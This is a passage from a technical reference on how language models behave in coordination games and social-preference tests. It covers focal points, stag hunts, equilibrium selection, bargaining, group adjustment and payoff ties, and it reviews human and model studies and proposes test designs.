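The Llama models scored higher than people even on the Nottingham questions, and the Qwen models came close. So part of the pooled models' deficit probably comes from mixing families that settle on different answers.

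Nobody given the "pick" instruction was trying to match anyone. The models scored higher than people there because their answers vary less than those of a group of people with different tastes, not because they coordinate better. The change from "pick" to "coordinate" is more informative, and it shows that most of the models' agreement was already present under "pick". People gained 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham, while Llama gained 0.22 and 0.29, and Qwen gained 0.15 both times.

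Some of it may not involve salience at all. Take a five-option question and a model that always chooses whatever comes first. Two of its runs are certain to match if they used the same order, and otherwise match one time in five on average. With three random orders of 30 runs each, the chance that two runs share an order is 29/89, so the expected normalised index is

$$5\left(\frac{29}{89} + \frac{60}{89}\cdot\frac{1}{5}\right) \approx 2.3.$$

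Only one of the model scores in the table is higher than that. The figure applies to a single model, or to several that saw the same three orders. If each of three pooled models had its own orders, the figure would drop to about 1.4, which is still well above 1. Shuffling the options for every run would bring it down to 1. A later section covers such corrections. This calculation doesn't show that the models were choosing by position, but an average of around 2 is only weak evidence that they share a sense of what stands out.

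Individual questions are more revealing than the averages. The gaps between models and people were largest on three of the Nottingham questions.

The options for times of the week were Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. People overwhelmingly chose Saturday night when guessing or coordinating. The models mostly split between two answers.

One question offered US states, including Florida, and one Canadian province, Ontario. People favoured Florida by a large margin, with a normalised index of 2.88 under "coordinate", while the models almost always defaulted to the first option. When Aharon and colleagues added a line recommending an option entirely different from the others, the models' index came to 2.86. This was close to the human figure, but the models now favoured Ontario, so a person paired with one of them would seldom have matched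 it.

For prizes, the options were to win champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People scored 1.46 when picking, 3.58 when guessing and 4.33 when coordinating, where they converged on money. The models scored 2.80, 1.89 and 2.71 respectively, so they agreed slightly more when picking than when coordinating. Their most common answer when coordinating was chocolate.

Aharon and colleagues also looked for a pattern in what the models find salient. They had GPT-5.2 label each option with one or more of four properties:

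- uniqueness, when it is the only option with some feature;
- uniqueness complement, when it is the only option without some feature;
- centrality, when the other options lie symmetrically around it;
- extremeness, when it has the most or least of something.

They then compared people's choices with those of GPT-oss-120B. In Amsterdam, people tended to choose extreme options when picking or guessing and the uniqueness complement when coordinating, a shift that team reasoning would produce. In Nottingham, people drew on every property except the uniqueness complement, whereas the model concentrated on central options. The finding is only suggestive, because another language model assigned these labels and one option can have several. It does fit the poor Nottingham results, since choosing a central option does little to match people who are thinking about Saturday night.

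### More reasoning and a prompt about culture

People seem to find focal points more easily when they think harder. In *Group behaviour in tacit coordination games with focal points*, Sitzia and Zheng (2019) found that groups chose the salient option more often than individuals did when the players' interests coincided. Groups also did better than individuals when finding the solution required some sophisticated thinking.

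Extra reasoning did not help the GPT-oss models in this way, and it often led them to choose the first item listed. Sometimes it led to answers that few people would give. When asked to choose from 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime. With a prompt about Nottingham's culture, GPT-oss-120B at its highest reasoning level often chose 1978, the year the football club Nottingham Forest won the league.

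Aharon and colleagues describe this as overthinking, and cite another example in which the model chose red from a list of colours because it is the club's colour. But red was also the most common answer among the people trying to coordinate in Mehta and colleagues' study. Odd reasoning can still lead to the human focal point, and a tester who looked only at the answer would not notice the reasoning was odd.

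The culture prompt was the most successful of the three tested. Its "coordinate" version told the model that it and its human partner were both from Nottingham, and that it should choose based on what the two of them, as people from Nottingham, would like to do or obtain. The Amsterdam questions had a matching version. The other two prompts, which recommended an unusual option or listed the four properties, had little effect on the pooled models. With the culture prompt, the "coordinate" average on the Nottingham questions rose from 2.50 to 2.66 for Llama and from 2.14 to 2.31 for Qwen, putting both above the 2.18 for people. The models' index reached 4.74 out of 5 on the question about times of the week, because they nearly always chose Saturday night, but the prompt made no difference on the question about states.

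Culture may not be the whole explanation. The standard prompt describes the partner as "another LLM", while the new one describes a human, so the models had a different partner as well as a different background. The choice of partner also affects how to judge the original gap, because a model that expects to play another model isn't obviously wrong to avoid the answer that people from Nottingham would give.

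The prompt also raised agreement under "pick", to 2.48 for Llama and 2.47 for Qwen on the Nottingham questions. Moving from "pick" to "coordinate" therefore raised Llama's index by only 0.18 and lowered Qwen's by 0.16. On the question about times of the week, the "pick" index was already 4.67. The prompt seems to have given the models a popular answer, which they used whether or not they had anyone to match. That helps an engineer who wants models to agree, but it is not much evidence that they became better at reasoning about a partner.

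Aharon and colleagues also tested coordination between people and a model. They drew 50 answers from people, 50 from GPT-oss-120B and 50 from the two combined, and compared the combined index with people's own. Under "coordinate", the combined index was lower by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. With the culture prompt, the differences fell to 0.09 and 0.49. The culture prompt therefore moved the model's answers closer to people's, although people would still have coordinated better among themselves.

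### Matching between models from different companies

When models from different companies match, it cannot be simply because they are copies of one model. In a small informal experiment, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each answered 75 short prompts, such as "A capital in Europe" and "An island". Each model was told that it was playing a coordination game with other AI models and would earn a point for every other model that gave exactly the same answer.

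The best possible score was 4 points per prompt. GPT-5 averaged 1.84, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in last place, averaged 1.64. Across all five models, a given pair matched about 43 per cent of the time. The models did well on concrete prompts, such as naming a European capital (Paris), and worse on open-ended ones. The person who ran the test had expected all five to agree on an island, a moon and the name of an AI model, but they didn't.

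One critic objected that the matches might reflect shared bias instead of coordination. All five models learned from much the same text, so they might all say Paris to anyone who asked for a European capital. The experiment had no human baseline and did not vary the prompt wording, and the critic argued that its design could not separate the two explanations.

The experimenter replied that the models' written reasoning showed that they understood the game. On the island prompt, Claude looked for an answer that other AI models would converge on and used the phrase "Schelling point", which does not appear in the instructions. This is reasonable evidence that the model was trying to coordinate, but weaker evidence that trying made any difference, especially since the island prompt was one where the models did not fully agree. The experimenter accepted that it would be interesting to see how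 the models answer when nobody mentions matching, as in the "pick" instruction. Without those answers, there is no way to tell how much of the 43 per cent the models would have reached anyway.

### What a focal choice reveals

A focal choice is evidence about what a model finds salient, or what it expects its partner to find salient, but it is poor evidence about what the model values. On the prize question, when the prompt recommended an unusual option, the models most often chose to win nothing, because every other option involved winning something. This does not show that they wanted to win nothing, and the people who chose glass over diamond presumably did not prefer glass either.

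But salience and preference can coincide, which makes the less absurd cases harder to interpret. According to Hargreaves Heap and colleagues, the study by Bardsley and colleagues found that people's choices in coordination games correlated with the favourites they named in a later questionnaire. A favourite is often what comes to mind first, and people may reasonably assume that others share it. If a model coordinates on "Saturday night", it may value leisure, it may have learned that people do, or the phrase may just have appeared more often in its training data than "Wednesday evening".

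The "pick" instruction comes closer to measuring a preference, since the model has no partner to consider, but a habit of choosing the first or central option will affect those choices too. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues' second experiment, which asked people to name their own favourite in each category and the other person's, suggests a more direct check. A tester can ask a model both questions in fresh conversations and compare the answers with its choices under "coordinate". If those choices match what it names as its partner's favourite, even where its own is different, the tester has learned about the model's beliefs. If they match its own favourite instead, a preference may be at work, though the model may also assume that its partner, particularly another copy of itself, will favour the same thing.

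## Testing choices between equilibria that differ in payoff and risk

Players have only the labels to guide their choice when every match gives the same payoff. A match that gives both players a higher payoff than another is sometimes also riskier to aim for. When it is, a player has to weigh the higher payoff against the chance that its partner will play safe.

The standard example is the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they both go after it, but either can catch a hare alone. The payoffs below come from the standard version that Affonso gave to 25 models.

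| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Model hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Model hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The game has an equilibrium where both players hunt stag and another where both hunt hare. A player who switched alone would lower their payoff from 4 to 3 in the first and from 2 to 0 in the second. In a third equilibrium, each player hunts stag with probability two thirds.

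Joint stag is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, meaning that it gives each player more points than joint hare does. Joint hare is the risk-dominant equilibrium, meaning that hare is the better choice when the other player is equally likely to choose stag or hare. Against such a player, stag yields 2 points on average and hare yields 2.5.

### The belief at which stag becomes the better choice

If the partner hunts stag with probability $q$, hunting stag yields $4q$ on average and hunting hare yields $3q + 2(1-q) = q + 2$. Stag is therefore better when $q$ is above 2/3.

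The same calculation works for any stag hunt. Let $a$ be the payoff for joint stag, $b$ for stag alone, $c$ for hare against stag and $d$ for joint hare. The threshold is

$$q^* = \frac{d-b}{(a-c)+(d-b)}.$$

Here $d-b$ is what a player loses by hunting stag when the partner hunts hare, and $a-c$ is what it gains by hunting stag when the partner does too. Joint hare is risk-dominant when the threshold is above one half. Affonso's riskier version has payoffs $a=5$, $b=0$, $c=4$ and $d=3$, so its threshold is 3/4. The two-equilibrium game with J and F near the start of this reference has a threshold of exactly one half, so neither of its equilibria is risk-dominant.

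All of these thresholds assume a player that counts only its own points. In the standard stag hunt, other aims require quite different beliefs:

| What the player cares about | Hunts stag if it puts the probability of stag |
|---|---|
| Its own points | above 2/3 |
| A small gap between the players | above 1/2 |
| The two players' total | above 1/6 |
| Its partner's points | anywhere |

A player that maximizes the expected total payoff compares $8q + 3(1-q)$ for stag with $3q + 4(1-q)$ for hare, so it hunts stag when $q > 1/6$. A player that dislikes payoff gaps tries to match its partner, so it picks whichever choice the partner is more likely to make. A generous player always hunts stag, because this gives the partner 4 points rather than 0 if the partner hunts stag, and 3 rather than 2 if it hunts hare.

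A model that hunts stag might therefore be selfish and confident in its partner, or doubtful about its partner but concerned for the total. Hunting hare has fewer possible explanations. A competent model that does so is not generous in this sense, and it cares about the total only if it is nearly sure that its partner will hunt hare. A tester who could hold the model's belief at 0.4 would separate a selfish model, which hunts hare, from one that counts the total, which hunts stag. A later section covers how to elicit beliefs.

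The tester can also change how risky stag is without changing the payoffs in either equilibrium, by changing only the payoff for hunting hare while the partner hunts stag. That payoff is 3 in the standard game. The next table compares three rules as it changes. The last rule picks the option whose worst possible payoff is higher.

| Hare against stag pays | Threshold | Payoff dominance | Risk dominance | Best worst case |
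|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | Stag | Stag | Hare |
| 2 | 0.50 | Stag | Either | Hare |
| 3 | 0.67 | Stag | Hare | Hare |
| 3.5 | 0.80 | Stag | Hare | Hare |

A model that always hunts stag fits the payoff-dominance rule, and one that switches from stag to hare as the payoff for hare rises fits risk dominance. A model that hunts hare even in the first row is more cautious than risk dominance requires. A selfish model with a fixed belief about its partner would switch once the threshold passed that belief, so one that was 75 per cent sure its partner would hunt stag would hunt hare only in the last row. But the belief would probably change with the payoffs, because the partner sees them too and is more likely to choose hare when the reward for it is higher.

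Affonso's two versions are less suited to this purpose because they differ in more than risk. The payoff for joint stag is twice that for joint hare in the standard version, but only 1.67 times in the riskier one. A fall in stag hunting between the two could reflect either the added risk or the lower payoff ratio.

### How people choose

People often end up in the lower-paying equilibrium. In *Communication in Coordination Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992) had paired players each choose between a safe option that paid 800 points regardless and a risky one that paid 1,000 if both chose it and nothing otherwise. The risky option has the higher expected payoff only if the partner chooses it with probability above 0.8. In the last eleven rounds, both players chose the safe option in 160 of 165 pairs. When both players could announce their intentions first, 91 per cent of pairs reached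 the higher-paying equilibrium. The announcements were not binding, so they presumably worked by changing what players expected each other to do.

The same team had already found that an option nobody should choose can affect which equilibrium people reach. In *Selection Criteria in Coordination Games* (1990), they added a third option that paid less than one of the others whatever the partner did. Changing the payoffs that the other two options earned against it moved play from one equilibrium to the other. A tester should therefore treat every payoff in the table as part of the test, including those that no competent player would expect to matter.

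Larger groups find it harder still. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, studied what economists now call a minimum-effort game. Groups of 14 to 16 people each chose an effort from 1 to 7. In cents, a player earned

$$60 + 20 \times (\text{lowest effort in the group}) - 10 \times (\text{own effort}).$$

Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose effort level 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a player who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. Any common effort level is an equilibrium because a player who deviates alone earns less, either by paying for wasted effort or by lowering the minimum.

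In the first round, 31 per cent of the 107 participants chose 7, but by the tenth, 72 per cent chose 1. When Van Huyck and colleagues ran the game with fixed pairs instead, 12 of 14 pairs reached the best equilibrium.

How sure a player must be of the others explains much of this. If a player is deciding between 7 and 1 and expects everyone else to choose one of the two, 7 is the better choice when the chance that all the others choose 7 is above one half. With one partner, the player has to be more than 50 per cent sure that the partner will choose 7. With 14 others who choose independently, the player has to be more than 95 per cent sure of each of them, because $0.95^{14}$ is only about 0.49. The same person could therefore sensibly choose 7 with one partner but 1 in a large group.

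Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, had ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, play 20 rounds of a stag hunt in which the group succeeded only if everyone joined in. The copies settled on the higher-payoff equilibrium, in which everyone chooses stag, whether they could observe one another's past choices or saw only an anonymous summary of the previous round. Ilami and Heydari had included the game as a control, expecting this difference in information not to matter. The copies may have answered "stag" out of habit, so the result doesn't show that Qwen is more trusting than people.

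One way to test for a habit would be to replace one of the copies with a program that always hunts hare. Stag could then never succeed, and any copy that paid attention to the results should give it up within a few rounds. (A later section takes up a minimum-effort game that 41 open-weight models played.)

### Harsanyi and Selten's procedure as a benchmark

If payoff dominance and risk dominance favor different equilibria, a theory needs a rule for choosing between them. The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a procedure in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988) that picks one equilibrium in any finite game and gives payoff dominance priority over risk dominance.

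Manning and Horton needed such a procedure to compare their simulated players with equilibrium play in about 1,500 games. One of these games has 10,051 symmetric equilibria, in which both players follow the same strategy, so "people will play an equilibrium" predicts very little there. They used a modified version of the procedure with four steps:

1. Find all the equilibria and put those that differ in only one player's strategy into the same group.
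2. Work out the lowest payoff each player can get within each group, and delete any group that is worse for both players than some other group.
3. Drop groups without a symmetric equilibrium, and choose the remaining group with the lowest score on a risk index.
4. If that does not yield a single symmetric equilibrium, start from the assumption that the players choose at random and trace a path from there to an equilibrium.

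In the standard stag hunt, the three equilibria differ in both players' strategies, so each forms its own group. Joint stag pays each player 4, joint hare pays 2, and the mixed equilibrium pays about 2.67. The second step deletes joint hare and the mixed equilibrium, leaving joint stag even though joint hare is risk-dominant.

The third step would not have helped to choose between joint stag and joint hare. Manning and Horton give the risk index as

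$$R(\sigma) = \sum_{i \neq j} \sigma_i \sigma_j \,[U_{ii} - U_{ji}]\,[U_{ii} - U_{ij}],$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the probability of option $i$ and $U_{ij}$ is the payoff from playing $i$ against $j$. In a pure equilibrium, one option has probability 1 and the others have probability 0, so every product $\sigma_i\sigma_j$ is zero and so is the index. If several pure equilibria reach this step and tie for the lowest score, the procedure keeps the one that the program happened to list first. About 59 per cent of the equilibria it selected were pure.

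Manning and Horton's procedure returned an equilibrium in 1,487 games, but 467 of these had only one symmetric equilibrium, which leaves 1,020 games with more than one to choose from. They report that the procedure selected payoff-dominant equilibria in 328 of these 1,020 games and risk-dominant ones in 1,026, which is more games than there were. The figure of 1,026 is therefore poor evidence that risk dominance usually decides such games.

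The benchmark of selected equilibria predicted people's choices poorly. Manning and Horton's best simulated players, which were GPT-4o with prompts based on theories of strategic reasoning, gave those choices 1.38 times as much probability as the benchmark did, but only 1.22 times as much as uniform random choice did. Random choice therefore gave them about 1.13 times as much probability as the benchmark did (1.38/1.22).

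This partly reflects how the scoring works. Manning and Horton assumed that people follow the selected equilibrium 80 per cent of the time and choose at random otherwise. In a game with ten options, a pure equilibrium then scores better than random choice only if more than about 43 per cent of people choose it, so it could be by far the most popular option and still score worse. The benchmark is more useful as a consistent definition of the "theoretically selected" option than as a standard of normal play.

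Manning and Horton's games could also supply new stag hunts for language models. In one group of games, players earn the number they name, plus a bonus if they both name the lowest number allowed. If the range is 5 to 14 and the bonus is 12, naming 14 guarantees 14 points, while naming 5 yields 17 if the partner does the same and 5 otherwise. Naming 5 is the better choice when $5 + 12q$ exceeds 14, where $q$ is the probability that the partner also names 5, so the threshold is 0.75. The threshold equals the width of the range divided by the bonus, so raising the bonus to 18 would lower it to 0.5. These games don't mention stags or hares, so a model is less likely to recognise them. Manning and Horton collected 100 choices from GPT-4o without special instructions in every sampled game, but they used these choices to predict human play and did not examine which equilibria the model favoured.

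### What a coordination score leaves out

Affonso's main finding is that the 25 models differed much less in coordination than in cooperation. Their coordination scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, with a standard deviation of about 6 per cent of the mean, while their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The similar coordination scores do not necessarily mean that the models agree about when to take a risk for a better equilibrium.

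The coordination score cannot support that conclusion, because it is just the share of rounds in which the two players' choices match. Suppose two copies of a model each hunt stag with probability $p$, independently of each other. They match with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

This is 0.68 when $p$ is either 80 or 20 per cent. In such a game, scores between 0.62 and 0.85 would fit stag shares of roughly 74 to 92 per cent and 8 to 26 per cent equally well.

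Affonso's score also averages over six games, only two of which are stag hunts. Another is matching pennies, where only one player wants to match. Two perfect players would match half the time, so a low score in that game is not a failure to coordinate.

The score is also limited for the nine frontier models because they played only against fixed programs, with one run for each combination of game and program. In coordination games, the programs always chose one option, always chose the other, or alternated. Against a program that always hunts hare, a model scores high by hunting hare too, whatever it would have preferred, so the score reflects how quickly the model adapts to the program.

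Affonso's preferred-option rate is the share of rounds in which a model chooses the option that leads to its better-paid equilibrium, so it would show which equilibrium the models favoured. In a stag hunt, it is the share of stag choices. Affonso reports no values for it, but the published dataset includes every round's choices, so the shares should be easy to calculate. The first round would be the most informative, because the model has not yet seen what its partner does.

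The cooperation rates can't fill this gap. The selfish option is always the best response in a prisoner's dilemma, but not in a stag hunt. With the same aims, GPT-5 Nano might defect in almost every prisoner's dilemma and hunt stag in every stag hunt, as long as it trusted its partner. A model that values cooperation might still hunt hare because it expects its partner to.

Affonso's result from two games of chicken is more relevant. In chicken, each player either swerves or goes straight. A player does best by going straight while the other swerves, but a collision is the worst outcome for both. In the pure equilibria, exactly one player swerves. Twenty of the 25 models went straight in fewer than 9 per cent of rounds. If two such models met, they would usually both swerve, and either could have done better by going straight.

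This might be caution or a habit of letting the other player win, because swerving is both the safe option and the deferential one. Cautious and deferential models would both swerve in chicken, but in a stag hunt a cautious model would hunt hare, while a deferential one would hunt stag, since stag always leaves its partner better off. A researcher could use how often the same 25 models hunt stag to start distinguishing these dispositions.

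### When the players prefer different equilibria

In a stag hunt, both players prefer the equilibrium where they both hunt stag. In the Battle of the Sexes, where the two matches pay (10, 7) and (7, 10), the players prefer different equilibria. Neither of these is payoff-dominant, and risk dominance doesn't separate them either, because the players face the same pair of possible losses in both. A selfish player should choose its preferred option if it thinks the probability that its partner will choose the same option is above 7/17, or about 41 per cent, and should otherwise choose the other option.

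Tiny conflicts of this kind can make it harder for people to coordinate, as Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich showed in their 2008 study of focal points. Players chose between the labels X and Y. When either match paid both players $5, about 76 per cent chose X, so two randomly paired players had a 64 per cent chance of matching. When matching on X instead paid one player $5 and the other $5.10, with the amounts reversed for Y, the chance of matching fell to 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from coin tosses.

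When the payoffs differed by ten cents, most players in both roles chose the label that paid their partner more. When the difference was a dollar or more, most players in both roles chose the label that paid themselves more. A tester who ran only one version might have concluded that people were generous or selfish, depending on the version. Crawford and colleagues explain both patterns by how players reason about their partners, without assuming that their values changed. Tests of language models should therefore include several sizes of payoff difference.

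The best-known result for language models, now mainly of historical interest, comes from *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4 played the Battle of the Sexes repeatedly against a partner that alternated between the two options. It kept choosing its own favourite, which lowered its own score. A player that always picks its favourite matches an alternating partner half the time and averages 5 points a round, while one that follows the pattern averages 8.5. GPT-4 could predict the partner's moves when asked, so it apparently had the right belief, but it began to alternate only when the prompt had it make a prediction before choosing.

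In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi and colleagues partially reran the test on two newer models, GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, using the same payoffs. GPT-4o's improvement over repeated rounds, described earlier, came when the players could not communicate. When they could exchange a message before every round, its coordination improved only slightly and stayed lower overall. Llama 4 Maverick improved a little without messages and got slightly worse with them.

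Messages greatly helped the people in Cooper and colleagues' experiment, but those players agreed about which equilibrium was better. Buscemi and colleagues also told each agent to be cooperative or selfish, and averaged the results over prompts in English, Arabic and Vietnamese, so the results are weak evidence of how either model behaves by default. The measure of success was again whether the choices matched, so a pair that took turns would score the same as a pair in which one player always gave in.

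Affonso's data come closer to a direct rerun of the GPT-4 test. The nine frontier models, which include Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all played the Battle of the Sexes against a program that alternates between the two options. A model that learned the pattern would match it in nearly every round, while one that behaved like GPT-4 would match it in half of them. The overall coordination score does not show which of these happened.

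### The Bargaining Table

Aharon and colleagues had two players, Blue and Orange, divide the disks on a board in a game called the Bargaining Table. If both assign a disk to the same player, that player gets the disk's value. If they disagree, each loses 20 per cent of that value.

Aharon and colleagues say that a game with $k$ disks has $2^{k+1}$ joint strategies, but this looks like a mistake. Each player can assign the disks in $2^k$ ways, so there are $2^k \times 2^k = 4^k$ combinations, or 1,024 rather than 64 with five disks. Their count of $2^k$ pure equilibria is correct, because the players are in equilibrium whenever they agree about every disk. The error matters for judging success, since the published count implies that a pair choosing at random would reach an equilibrium half the time. With five disks, such a pair would reach one only once in 32 attempts on average.

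Each disk is like a small Battle of the Sexes with a very low penalty for conflict. Suppose Blue thinks that Orange will concede a disk worth $v$ with probability $q$. Claiming the disk yields $qv - 0.2(1-q)v$ on average, and conceding it yields $-0.2qv$. Claiming is better when

$$q > \tfrac{1}{7}.$$

A selfish player should therefore claim any disk it has more than about a 14 per cent chance of getting. A player that values the total points cares only about agreeing, so it should claim a disk when $q$ is above one half. If a model knows that its partner has, say, a 30 per cent chance of conceding a disk, and concedes the disk itself, it is giving up points.

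The human data came from students who had played the game in an earlier study. Aharon and colleagues matched the students' choices with those of simple programs and of GPT-oss. These are the total points when each of them played Blue against students playing Orange:

| Blue player | Blue's points | Orange's points |
|---|---|---|
| **Students** | 23.8 | 27.6 |
| **Cooperative program** | 31.7 | 33.9 |
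| **Greedy program** | 37.5 | −11.1 |
| **GPT-oss** | 29.1 | 31.7 |

The greedy program earned the most for itself, as expected from the low threshold. It also badly hurt its partner's score, and two greedy programs playing each other would score −20.8 each. GPT-oss earned about 8 points less than the greedy program, but its partner earned nearly 43 points more than the greedy program's partner. Taken alone, this result looks like concern for the partner.

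The results with other prompts make that reading doubtful. When Aharon and colleagues told GPT-oss-120B to maximise its own payoff, it averaged 27.3 points as Blue. It averaged 28.5 without that instruction and 29.1 when told to maximise the total. The selfish instruction therefore slightly lowered the model's own score, which stayed far below the greedy program's. The model may have failed to identify claiming disks as a way to raise its score, or it may have predicted more resistance than the students offered. Either way, its scores under selfish and cooperative instructions were too similar to show that it was conceding disks for its partner's sake.

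Model size mattered more than the amount of reasoning. GPT-oss-120B contested fewer disks than GPT-oss-20B. Human partners of the larger model averaged 32.0 points with the basic prompt, compared with 18.8 for partners of the smaller one. More reasoning did not improve either player's payoff. With the basic prompt, Llama and Qwen models conceded slightly less than GPT-oss and earned slightly more.

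### Models that do not settle

Over repeated rounds, players also have to stop changing their choices once they are close to an equilibrium. Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, found that language models are bad at this. In their game, each group member names a number, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. After every round, all members learn whether the sum was too high or too low, and in half of the games they also learn by how much. Nobody sees anyone else's number.

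Any set of numbers with the right sum is an equilibrium, and all of these equilibria give the same payoff. The players' problem is deciding who should adjust. If three players are 30 short and each adds 30, the group overshoots by 60. They would succeed if each added 10, or if one added 30 and the others did not change their numbers, but they have no way to agree on either plan.

Maini and colleagues compared human groups of 2 to 17 players with groups of older DeepSeek, Llama and Gemini models. In groups of two or three, people who knew the size of the error needed 4.3 rounds on average, while the models needed between 5.0 and 11.3, depending on the model and prompt. When they knew only the direction of the error, people needed 9.3 rounds and the models were slightly to considerably faster. Knowing the size of the error helped people a great deal, but most of the models gained little from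 it or did worse.

Part of the reason is overreaction. On average, human groups corrected about 77 per cent of their error in one round, and model groups corrected about 139 per cent. If those averages held in every round, people would approach the target from one side, with 23 per cent of the previous error left after each round. The models would overshoot it by 39 per cent of the previous error each time, swinging back and forth around the target.

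Some people also kept the same number throughout a game, which left fewer players to adjust. In games where players knew the size of the error, 19 per cent of people did this in groups of 10 or more, compared with 4 per cent in groups of two or three. No model did this in any condition. Mixing different models in one group did not solve the problem.

Such switching could easily distort the results of a repeated stag hunt. A model that prefers both players to choose stag but keeps trying the other option would look less willing to take risks than it is, and its partner might reasonably stop trusting it to choose stag. A tester should analyse the first round separately and record how often a model changes its choice after a successful match.

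Training can also reduce the tendency to switch. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, rewarding it for keeping its number if it gave a coherent reason based on the group's needs. It got no reward for changing its number. After training, the model kept its number more often.

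## Testing choices that leave the model's own payoff unchanged

A model that chooses stag in a stag hunt may be generous, or it may expect its partner to choose stag too. A payoff tie rules out the second explanation if the model alone decides and only its partner's payoff varies. The model then has no selfish reason to prefer either option and no partner's move to predict.

Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, gave 26 people in Berkeley a choice of this kind. Each person chose between payoffs of (400, 400) and (750, 400) units, where the partner's payoff comes first and the chooser's second, as they will from here on. Eighteen people, or 69 per cent, chose (750, 400). A hundred units were worth a dollar, so the other eight declined to give a stranger $3.50 at no cost to themselves.

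Charness and Rabin point out that this reluctance is most likely to appear when the chooser's payoffs are exactly tied, because acting on it then costs the chooser nothing. People rarely pay to act on it. When the options were (800, 200) and (0, 0), none of 36 people chose (0, 0), although giving up only 200 units ($2) would have removed a gap of 600 units.

The eight may have wanted equal payoffs, or they may have wanted not to fall behind. A second tie, in which the partner can only be level or behind, separates these motives:

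| Disposition | (400, 400) or (750, 400) | (200, 400) or (400, 400) |
|---|---|---|
| Generosity, or the largest total | (750, 400) | (400, 400) |
| Equality | (400, 400) | (400, 400) |
| Competitiveness (being ahead) | (400, 400) | (200, 400) |
| Self-interest | Either | Either |

Charness and Rabin tested the second pair only in a game where the partner moved first and could take 450, leaving the chooser 900. When the partner let the chooser decide instead, 35 per cent of choosers gave the partner 200 rather than 400. Some may have been competitive, but others may have been punishing the partner for a move that had just cost them 500 units.

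A partner's first move can also make people kinder. When the partner had passed up (750, 0) to let the chooser decide, 94 per cent chose (750, 400) over (400, 400). When the partner had passed up (550, 550), only 67 per cent did, about the same as with no first move. A prompt for a language model should therefore make clear whether the partner did anything to bring about the choice.

Ties can also be used to test how a chooser weighs two other people's payoffs. In one of Charness and Rabin's three-person games, the chooser received a fixed amount, which the experimenters kept secret to discourage comparisons. Of 24 choosers, 54 per cent preferred giving the other two (750, 375) to giving them (400, 400). In a similar game, where the larger total left one person with nothing, only 18 per cent of 22 choosers preferred (1200, 0) to (400, 400), although (1200, 0) has a larger total than (750,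 375).

### The tied item in a standard questionnaire

Psychologists call the weight a person gives to other people's payoffs relative to their own social value orientation (SVO). *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) introduced a measure with six main items, each offering a range of ways to divide points between the chooser and another person. One item is an exact tie for the chooser, who gets 85 points whatever they choose, while the other person gets anything from 15 to 85.

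The measure turns the six answers into an angle. If $\bar{s}$ is the average number of points the chooser takes and $\bar{o}$ is the average they give, then

$$\mathrm{SVO} = \arctan\frac{\bar{o}-50}{\bar{s}-50}.$$

A perfectly selfish person takes 92.5 points on average and gives between 44.2 and 55.8, depending only on the tied item. Their score is 7.82 degrees if they give the other person 85 in that item, and −7.82 if they give 15. The most common score in Murphy and colleagues' sample was 7.82. People with this score gave the other person as much as possible in the tied item, but took the most for themselves in every item where giving more would have reduced their own payoff.

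The final category doesn't show this difference, because Murphy and colleagues class anyone between −12.04 and 22.45 degrees as an individualist. A tester interested in ties needs the answer to the tied item itself. That answer is still of limited use, because giving 85 is the generous option, the equal one and the one with the largest total. Only a competitive chooser would give 15. Charness and Rabin's first tie is more informative because its equal option and its generous option are different.

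Whether a choice is a tie depends on what the chooser cares about. Another item offers divisions ranging from 100 points for the chooser and 50 for the other person to 50 for the chooser and 100 for the other person. Every division adds up to 150 points, so the item is a tie for someone who cares only about the total. Their score can be anywhere from 37.09 to 52.91 degrees, depending on which division they pick.

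### Charging for generosity

A tie can show which option a model prefers but not how strongly. A model that would give up half its points to help its partner would choose (750, 400) over (400, 400), but so would a model that helps only when it loses nothing. To tell them apart, the tester can keep (400, 400) fixed and gradually lower the chooser's payoff in the generous option.

Suppose the chooser puts weight $w$ on the partner's payoff and $1-w$ on its own, which is the form Charness and Rabin use. It values (400, 400) at 400. With a price of $c$, it values the generous option at

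$$(1-w)(400-c) + 750w = 400 - c + w(350+c),$$

so it prefers that option when

$$w > \frac{c}{350+c}.$$

| Price | Generous option | Chosen if the weight on the partner exceeds | People who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (750, 400) | 0 | 69% |
| 1 | (750, 399) | 0.003 | |
| 10 | (750, 390) | 0.028 | |
| 25 | (750, 375) | 0.067 | 48–50% |

The human figures come from two separate groups. Helping left the payoffs of the 26 people in the first group unchanged, while the 80 people in the second had to give up 25 units to help, so the fall of about 20 points is only a rough estimate. Still, about half of the second group gave up the 25 units to help someone who would end up with twice as much as they had.

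A model that gives up 10 of its own payoff to be generous, but chooses (400, 400) when it would have to give up 25, has a weight between 0.028 and 0.067. If it is still generous at 25, its weight is higher, and the tester should keep raising the amount to find it. A model that maximizes the two players' combined payoff would stay generous until the amount reached 350, when both options total 800.

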